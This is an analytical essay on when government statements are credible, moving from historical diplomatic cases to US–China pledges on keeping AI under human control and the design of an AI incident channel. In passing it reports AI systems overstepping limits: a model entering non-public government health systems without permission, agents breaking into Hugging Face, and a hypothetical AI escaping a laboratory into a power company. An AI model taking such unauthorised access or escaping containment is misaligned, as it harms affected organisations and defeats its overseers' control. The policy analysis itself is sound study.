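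Audience costs depend on what the audience wants. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier, and that leaders usually make threats vague enough to leave themselves a way out. Audience costs are especially doubtful for promises of restraint, because a leader who promises not to build a weapon and then builds it may face no punishment at home if the public, the army or the ruling party wanted the weapon anyway. The rival also has to be able to see that a domestic audience could punish the leader, which is harder when the leader controls the press and faces no competitive elections. Jessica Weeks has argued that in some authoritarian states, elites can punish the leader instead of voters doing so.

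### Why governments also talk in private

An audience can make a government's statement more credible, but it can also make it harder for the other side to give way. This is one reason governments make some important statements in private, even when they want to be believed. Shuhei Kurizaki (2007) studied threats in which the threatened government would lose face by conceding publicly.

Suppose a government would lose 20 by conceding and 40 in a war, and it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival's threat of war is real. Its expected loss from standing firm is then 32. If the threat is private, the government loses less by conceding, so it concedes. If the threat is public and conceding would also mean a loss of face worth 15, the total loss from conceding is 35, so it stands firm. A private threat can therefore succeed where an equally credible public one would fail. Trager points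 out that choosing to speak privately doesn't make the threat any more believable in Kurizaki's model, but it doesn't make it worthless either.

Kristopher Ramsay (2011) considered talk before bargaining begins. A government that takes a hard line might get better terms, but it might also convince its rival that negotiating is pointless. A government that badly needs an agreement will therefore avoid sounding too tough, while a government that can manage without one can take the risk. Sartori thinks this is related to Trager's point that large demands are credible because they might lead to no agreement.

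These models show that private talk could be informative. To find out whether governments learn from it, researchers have studied what officials wrote at the time.

### British officials before 1914

From the 1850s, the British Foreign Office printed nearly all its important documents in a collection called the Confidential Print, for ministers, senior officials and the monarch. Trager (2017), in *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, used this collection to record each conclusion British officials drew about other European powers' intentions between 1855 and July 1914, and what they based it on. A second dataset covers the security-related demands, offers and assurances that other European powers made between 1900 and the outbreak of war.

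According to Sartori's review, British officials drew a much larger share of their conclusions from diplomacy than from military evidence such as weapons programmes or the balance of power. They also learned more from the threats of weaker adversaries. Trager's theory predicts this, because a weak state takes a bigger risk by provoking a stronger one.

This is good evidence that officials took private diplomacy seriously, but Sartori gives several reasons for caution. Officials may write to win an argument or impress their superiors, and they may not know why they reached a conclusion. Diplomats also mostly report what other diplomats tell them, so a study of War Office papers might have found more conclusions based on weapons.

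Todd Hall, another reviewer, adds that the documents can't show which signals officials overlooked. He also points out that the diplomats of this period were experienced and shared an understanding of the rules, so the results may not apply where governments lack that understanding. A record of how often officials drew conclusions from talk also doesn't show how often those conclusions were right.

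### What the White House heard about Berlin

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, directly compared words with actions during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They expected private statements to be clearer than public ones, because a public statement has to address several audiences at once and competes with thousands of others. This reasoning differs from Farrell and Gibbons's, in which a second listener changes the speaker's incentive to lie.

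Katagiri and Min explain the method in detail in an April 2018 draft. For private statements, they used 3,977 State Department documents, mostly telegrams from American diplomats in Bonn, Moscow and Berlin. For public statements, they used 10,715 transcripts of broadcasts and press releases collected by American intelligence. They used another 3,726 White House documents to see what officials there were thinking. They also searched newspaper reports for hostile military actions and found 91. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained convoys and other transport.

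They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and labelled a sample of 1,909 by hand, according to whether each passage expressed Soviet willingness to use force or, in the White House papers, described officials perceiving it. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest, and tested whether White House officials wrote more documents expressing concern in weeks with more threats or hostile actions. The table shows the estimated effect of one additional signal, counting only statements by senior Soviet figures. The ranges reflect results with and without controls for other events.

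| Additional signal | Immediate rise in White House concern | Long-term rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

The effect of public threats was too small to distinguish from zero. The published paper also ranks actions first, private statements second and public statements last. This is the opposite of what audience costs would suggest.

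The results don't prove that private threats caused the concern. A confrontation at a checkpoint could have led Soviet diplomats to complain and White House officials to worry in the same week, even if nobody in the White House read the complaint. The private documents also include only what American diplomats thought was worth reporting. The study measured only signs that the Soviet Union might use force, so it can't show whether private promises of restraint would have been equally persuasive.

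Actions can also be misread. Katagiri and Min recall that in October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States put its forces worldwide on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Many Soviet leaders thought Richard Nixon had done it to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Even an expensive signal can convey little to a rival if it could have been meant for someone else.

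### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In a joint statement, they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said that neither side would seek military superiority.

Neither leader learned much from the first part. Reagan had been using the phrase in public since 1982, and any leader who expected a nuclear war to destroy his own country could agree to it, including one who hoped to gain an advantage by building more missiles. Aumann's objection applied to the promise not to seek superiority, because a leader who was seeking it would have made the same promise. Less than a year later, at their summit in Reykjavik, they failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons because Reagan would not accept the limits Gorbachev wanted on American missile defence.

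The actions that followed were much harder to fake. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors visit its missile sites. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in May 1988. That December, Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people without asking for anything in return. These steps fit Kydd's theory of reassurance, because a government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed the forces it was giving up.

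By the end of May 1988, Reagan was saying that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. This was after the missile treaty and the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but before the troop cuts. The first two costly steps could therefore explain part of his change of mind, but the troop cuts were not needed for it.

The talks themselves may also have mattered. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared theories of how governments judge an adversary's intentions, using cases including American views of the Soviet Union in these years. She found that leaders pay particular attention to vivid information, such as their own impressions of a counterpart, and sometimes overlook costly actions. Intelligence agencies, she found, rely more on what they know about the adversary's weapons. Reagan may therefore have learned more from hours of conversation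 with Gorbachev than from the sentence they agreed on.

Gorbachev also had reasons to cut military spending regardless of the statement, since the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. The phrase may have made the later agreements easier to defend at home, but there is little reason to think it caused them.

On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued a joint statement repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. That day, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history, and three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

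Russia did not clearly break the statement by doing any of this. The five governments had said nuclear weapons should deter aggression and prevent war, but they had not promised to avoid threats or keep out of conventional wars. A government that planned to invade its neighbour and use nuclear threats to keep others from intervening could sign as easily as one with no such plan, so the other four could learn nothing about Russia's intentions from its signature.

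The statement also deserves little credit for the fact that Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Russia already had strong reasons not to, including the danger of retaliation and the likely reaction of China and India.

The January statement did give other governments something to quote. In November 2022, Russia's foreign ministry reaffirmed it. Later that month, according to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping repeated that nuclear war should never be fought and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. This may have made it slightly more embarrassing for Russia to continue its threats. But China's words carried more weight than the general principle had in January, because China was now opposing a specific act by a country that depended on it.

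The 1985 and 2022 statements used the same wording, but the governments acted differently after each one, and nobody could have predicted that from the statements.

### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not rule out ordinary spying for national security.

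Xi had a more immediate reason to agree than either leader had in Geneva. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015, Obama signed an order that let his government impose sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their work. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi then sent a senior security official to Washington for several days of talks, which produced the agreement.

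In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked in China's interests. Successful intrusions by these groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and was steepest in the summer of 2015, as the two governments neared agreement.

The timing suggests that the pledge did not cause most of the fall. The criminal charges and the threat of sanctions fit the timing better, although FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the apparent decline may be due to hackers becoming more careful.

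China still needed to know which spying it had to stop to avoid sanctions, and the threat of sanctions alone could not have made that clear. If China had thought the United States would punish all spying, it would have had little reason to stop only the commercial kind. The pledge separated commercial spying from other kinds, which probably helped because each government preferred agreeing on that distinction to a damaging dispute during Xi's visit.

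The pledge also gave the United States a standard for judging what China did next, and American companies and security firms could check some of that conduct without China's cooperation. By contrast, an outsider can test a promise about intentions only after it is too late.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, and the following month American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers with stealing commercial secrets. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The United States had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports, partly in response to technology theft, so China could no longer avoid a major economic dispute by keeping its promise on hacking.

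## What the United States and China have said and done about loss of control

Obama and Xi announced the hacking pledge together, but the US and Chinese governments have rarely agreed on a shared text about loss of control over AI. Most of the record consists of officials' remarks to reporters and *readouts*, the summaries that each government publishes of its own meetings. A government doesn't need the other side's consent for what it writes in its own readout, and it can leave out anything it would rather not have promised.

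### Shared wording, 2023 and 2024

The Bletchley Declaration is the oldest and broadest text on the subject that both governments have signed. 28 countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable AI models might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible causes. The declaration did not oblige them to act on the warning.

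At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a more specific statement. It described models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The United States signed it, but China, which attended the summit, did not.

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk directly about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

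Presidents Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments' readouts affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most precise sentence about human control that the two countries share, and it covers only that decision. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and had been urging China and Russia to match it, so only China's agreement was new. Neither government said how the other could check that it was following the policy.

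### What each government wrote alone

Xi's usual wording on loss of control comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023. One of its many clauses calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He used nearly the same words in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen that November.

Chinese technical guidance is much more explicit about the danger. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns that future systems might acquire resources, replicate themselves and compete with people for control. The second version, published in September 2025, treated loss of control as a threat to human survival and made preventing it a guiding principle. The framework is voluntary and written for Chinese developers and regulators, not foreign governments.

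Chinese documents use "controllable" in two senses. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, referring to how AI systems behave. In the same speech he called for AI chips and software that were "independently controllable", meaning free of dependence on foreign suppliers, a concern tied to American export controls.

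American documents from the same period mention catastrophe less. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked a Biden order that required companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The White House's official summary of the India summit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists the rejection of global governance among Kratsios's themes.

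When the Trump administration does write about control, it usually means that the government's own AI systems should do what officials want. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into controlling AI, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

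### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the United States and China would establish a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported that he said the two countries could have this conversation because the United States was "in the lead". The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that both leaders had discussed how to regulate AI and had agreed to start talks between their governments.

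The American and Chinese written summaries of the visit differed in emphasis. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, compared the two versions in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Liu concluded that Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine, and that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability". An account from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, and credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

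The US and Chinese governments' positions moved further apart at international meetings on AI over the summer, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. In July, Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had left to his premier, Li Qiang, in the two previous years.

### Washington, September 2026

The AI talks began as part of the trade talks. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic relations with the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI emergencies. *US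 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control". Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the post as a sign that Trump still opposed guardrails, and noted that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

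The White House published the American list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late the next day. Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September, with AI as the seventh of eight items. The passages on AI are so alike that the two sides must have negotiated them together, though some differences remain. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages.

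| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |

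The last row shows an outright discrepancy. The White House reported an agreement on terminology, but the Chinese government's version, published afterwards, never used the agreed term.

The difference could affect what the talks are about. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that may not exist yet, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general because he dislikes the old one. An American reference to the risks of SI may therefore mean the risks of ordinary chatbots, and should not be read as an admission that the government fears machines beyond human control.

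According to the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the Chinese statement as light on details.

Within days, Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that the American government had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

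### What is known about the incident channel

Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury published the text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him cautioning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

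As he described it, the channel would let each government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the November exchange was still unscheduled and that neither government had explained who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what the recipient of a warning should do. The Chinese summary did not list testing or human authority over important decisions as topics for discussion, so for now those are only American expectations.

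Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement that created the hotline had an annex specifying the cables, equipment and route. In 1971 the two governments agreed to use it to tell each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The United States and China have published nothing comparable for AI.

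A recent case shows why the missing definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. The harm was apparently small, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the computers had been Chinese, the public statements would not have helped an American official decide whether to send an alert. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

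Officials also might not use the channel under pressure. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", meaning recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up. The journal is written mainly for officials at home, but the party uses it to set out its thinking. The phrase comes from the same debate about runaway AI that Trump has tended to dismiss.

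Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the official Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The sentence comes at the end of a long paragraph, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

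The readout presents this as Xi's view of what the countries *should* do and records no reply from Trump. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records a more general agreement to map out an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

Trump and Bessent described a more productive conversation about AI. Trump said he wanted "joint guardrails". The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into what it meant. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions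 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he called this one of the major achievements of the trip.

| | Chinese readout | American officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI in general | Xi says both countries should ensure it | Bessent, before the meeting, expects an exchange of good practice |
| Humans in military decisions | No mention | Bessent says the leaders agreed on it |
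| Guardrails | No mention | Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" |
| Dialogue and incident channel | No mention | Bessent, before the meeting, says Shenzhen will advance the dialogue |
| "Super intelligence" | Only in Trump's reported words | Trump and Bessent use it throughout |

The Chinese government translated Trump's term this time, as *chaoji zhineng*, but only when reporting what he said. In 杨 and 王's account, he proposes more cooperation on "agricultural products, energy, super intelligence and other areas", a list that makes super intelligence sound like an export. A few lines earlier, Xi uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI.

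China's omission of the military point from its readout doesn't prove that nothing happened. China may have considered the conversation informal, or it may not have wanted to be held to the point. Bessent, meanwhile, had an achievement to advertise. In 2024, however, both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons, so nobody had to rely on one side's memory. The claim about military decisions would be far broader than that sentence, and only one government has made it.

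Bessent's wording also changed as he spoke. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. A drone that picked its own targets with no person involved in the choice would break the first version, but it could satisfy the last if a general had ordered the operation. American policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that allows some autonomous weapons, so the last version would require little or nothing new of the United States. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

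It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Neither the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters's report of Bessent's remarks the next day indicates that officials held a session of the dialogue there. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the exchange. They should next meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

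### What the governments did in the meantime

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not import the chips had been renting time on them in overseas data centres. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

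Bessent defended both policies in the same interview. He said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own.

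The rule may well slow Chinese AI, but it does nothing to slow American AI. China has long argued that such controls exist to hold its companies back, and a Chinese official could reasonably see the rule as part of an attempt to win the AI race. An American official could answer that fewer chips in China also means fewer dangerous systems there.

Trump has been open about wanting to win. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September he played down the need to slow development and told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). At the September summit he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By November he was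 talking about joint guardrails, but his government had not announced any limit on what American companies may build.

While making statements about human control, China is also trying to lead the world in AI. In 2017, its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it published a plan called "AI Plus", which aims to have AI agents and similar tools in use across 90 per cent of the relevant parts of the economy by 2030. Chinese regulators require companies to register public chatbots and label AI-generated content, but those rules mostly concern the systems' output. The framework that warns of loss of control is not binding on developers.

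The restraint that required the most sacrifice in this period came from companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in the company's AI development. He acknowledged that Chinese companies might pull ahead as a result, "creating significant national security risk". OpenAI's Sam Altman cut back his company's development the same month and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

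When a company pauses like this, it loses time to its competitors, including Chinese ones. But Amodei and Altman made these decisions themselves, and either could reverse his own without asking the government. Trump was arguing against a slowdown in the same weeks, so the pauses are poor evidence of what his administration would do.

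## Do the statements on AI meet the conditions

Suppose a US official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China would slow its AI development if it were sure the United States would too. The official then reads that Xi wants AI to stay under human control. If 95 per cent of governments willing to slow down would say that, and 90 per cent of those determined to race would too, the official's estimate should rise only to 41 per cent. If 80 per cent of willing governments but only 40 per cent of racing ones would make a different statement, reading that one instead should raise the estimate to 57 per cent.

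These figures are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether a government planning to race would have said the same thing. It also matters whether the listener would act differently if it believed the statement, and whether some other audience would punish the government for a false one.

| Statement | Would a racing government say it? | Would a rival that believed it act differently? | Does a second audience make it costly? | What it conveys | Confidence |
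|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Yes | No | Hardly | Almost nothing | High |
| Humans decide on nuclear weapons | Yes, and probably mean it | Slightly | Hardly | Something about nuclear risk, nothing about the race | Fairly high |
| Humans take part in military decisions | Yes | Possibly | Slightly | Very little | Moderate |
| We will report incidents | Yes | Only once reports arrive | Yes, for actual reports | Little, though an early report could convey a lot | Moderate |
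| Warnings to people at home | Less often | Slightly | Somewhat | A little about beliefs, hardly anything about plans | Low |

### Keeping AI under human control

Even a government racing to build the most powerful AI wants that AI to obey it, so the usual promise to keep AI under human control commits it only to something it already wants. Racing governments differ from more cautious ones in how likely they think a loss of control is and how much speed they would give up to prevent it, and the promise doesn't address either of these.

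The listener also can't be sure what the words mean. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" and generally treats it as the opposite of control, however the writer defines control. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, sees a similar problem with "controllable", which Chinese documents use in two senses.

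McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI policy and corporate governance, and found areas of strong and moderate overlap. This overlap is better evidence of shared concerns than a summit speech, because many such documents are meant to guide people within each country. But governments that want different things can still use similar language, as they do in a pooling equilibrium.

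Repeating the formula does not obviously hurt Xi with any audience, since it suits Chinese regulators, foreign governments and anyone worried about American companies. Trump's call for "joint guardrails" is slightly more informative because it departs from what he usually tells his supporters and the AI industry. However, "guardrails" is vague enough to be compatible with opposing global regulation of AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he said at the same meeting that the United States opposed such regulation. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) also reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

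### Humans in nuclear and military decisions

The nuclear pledge is easier to believe, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government adopted the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, each would keep its promise even if the other didn't. But a government can keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons and still develop AI as fast as it likes, so the pledge is not evidence of how either will act in the AI race.

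If believed, the pledge could still reassure a government that suspects its rival of automating nuclear launches and might automate its own to keep up. But outsiders can't check who or what makes the decision to launch. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that nuclear forces are too sensitive for much transparency soon, and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Without such a ban, a president could keep the final decision but have only minutes to judge an AI system's warning of incoming missiles.

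Sun would like the two countries to extend the principle to other strategic weapons and persuade other nuclear powers to adopt it. Some former American officials also see nuclear risk as a promising subject. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks to rate 12 possible topics for the dialogue. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of productive talks. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

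A promise about military decisions in general is much harder to believe. Drones that pick targets without waiting for a person may react faster, so each side would like the other to keep people involved, whatever it plans to do itself. Aumann's objection therefore applies to Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement, even if Xi did agree to it. Commanders might object to a strict promise, which would make it somewhat costly, but Bessent's wording is so loose that they would have little to object to.

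### Why a government might report an incident, or hide it

Agreeing to an incident channel doesn't require either country to slow down, so a racing government could agree to it as readily as a cautious one. A report of an incident sent through the channel could be much more informative.

Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and gets into the computers of a Chinese power company. If the United States reports this before China has noticed, China will search its systems and remove the intruder. An American government that had broken in on purpose would keep quiet to avoid that response. Because the two types of sender want different responses, China can believe the report even though it is costless. The report may also contain technical details that China can check.

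If China finds the intrusion first, an American explanation is much less convincing, because a government caught spying would also call it an accident.

This gives a government good reason to report early, but it also has reasons to wait. Suppose any report does the United States 10 units of harm, because it is embarrassing, reveals something about American models and could give China an excuse for new restrictions. If China finds the intrusion and hears nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that it treats the intrusion as an attack and retaliates, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. An early report removes this risk, and an explanation after the discovery cuts it to 10 per cent.

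| What the United States does | Loss if China never notices | Expected loss if China notices |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at once | 10 | 10 |
| Explains only if China notices | 0 | 20 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 30 |

If the United States had to choose between reporting at once and saying nothing, it would report whenever China had more than a one in three chance of noticing. The option of explaining later raises that threshold to one in two. China could encourage earlier reports by making clear that it won't believe late ones.

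An accident that stays inside a laboratory may have almost no chance of being discovered, so the government will usually prefer silence. Yet such an accident could be the clearest evidence anyone has that control is failing. The main reason to report it would be to stop the rival from making the same mistake. If reporting harms the sender by 10 and a shared catastrophe would harm it by 100, a warning is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points, and few warnings about a single accident would do that.

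A government may also report late because it doesn't know what has happened. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI, while governments hold the authority. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Xiao points out that an open-source Chinese model helped contain them. The companies dealt with that emergency before the two governments had a channel for such incidents.

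False alarms are also a problem. A government that is behind might exaggerate an accident to persuade its rival to stop a promising line of research. Another might report a minor break-in of its own so that its rival will believe its excuse for a serious one. A nervous official might report too much.

False alarms do more harm when responding to an alert is more burdensome. Suppose the receiver would lose 20 by ignoring a real alert. If it would lose 1 by checking its computers, it should do so as long as at least 5 per cent of alerts are real. If it has to stop training a model and would lose 15 by doing so, at least 75 per cent have to be real. The receiver can therefore keep responding to requests for a quick check despite many false alarms, but not to requests to slow down.

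Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts about incidents, but not accusations or policy disputes. Civilian agencies would run the channel and use it routinely, so that officials know how it works before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adding a joint review after each incident. The review should make late and false reports easier to detect, which would give each government a reputation to protect.

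But the other side also has to answer the call. Karson and Koh recall that China didn't answer calls on the hotline between the capitals after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI incident might be over by then.

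### Warnings to people at home

A leader who warns his own officials about AI risks having them act on the warning. Chinese officials who became worried enough might delay the AI projects that the government wants them to adopt. A racing government therefore has some reason to avoid such warnings, so any it does give could be more informative than its speeches to foreigners. Farrell and Gibbons's one-sided discipline works the same way, because the home audience's reaction discourages a leader from misleading the foreign one.

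However, the warnings have to be about loss of control. In a July 2026 commentary in *Qiushi*, Wen Ping argues that technology must always remain a human tool, and worries mainly that people will give up their own judgement and let algorithms run their lives. Wen Ping calls for ethics reviews and clearer legal responsibility for companies, but says little about systems that escape control and insists that this is not opposition to the technology. A government racing to develop AI could publish all of this without slowing down.

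The November *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" is more relevant. It suggests that people near the top of the party take runaway AI seriously enough to discuss it with officials. But a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason both to reach one first and to fear it. The article is therefore better evidence of what the party believes than of what it will do.

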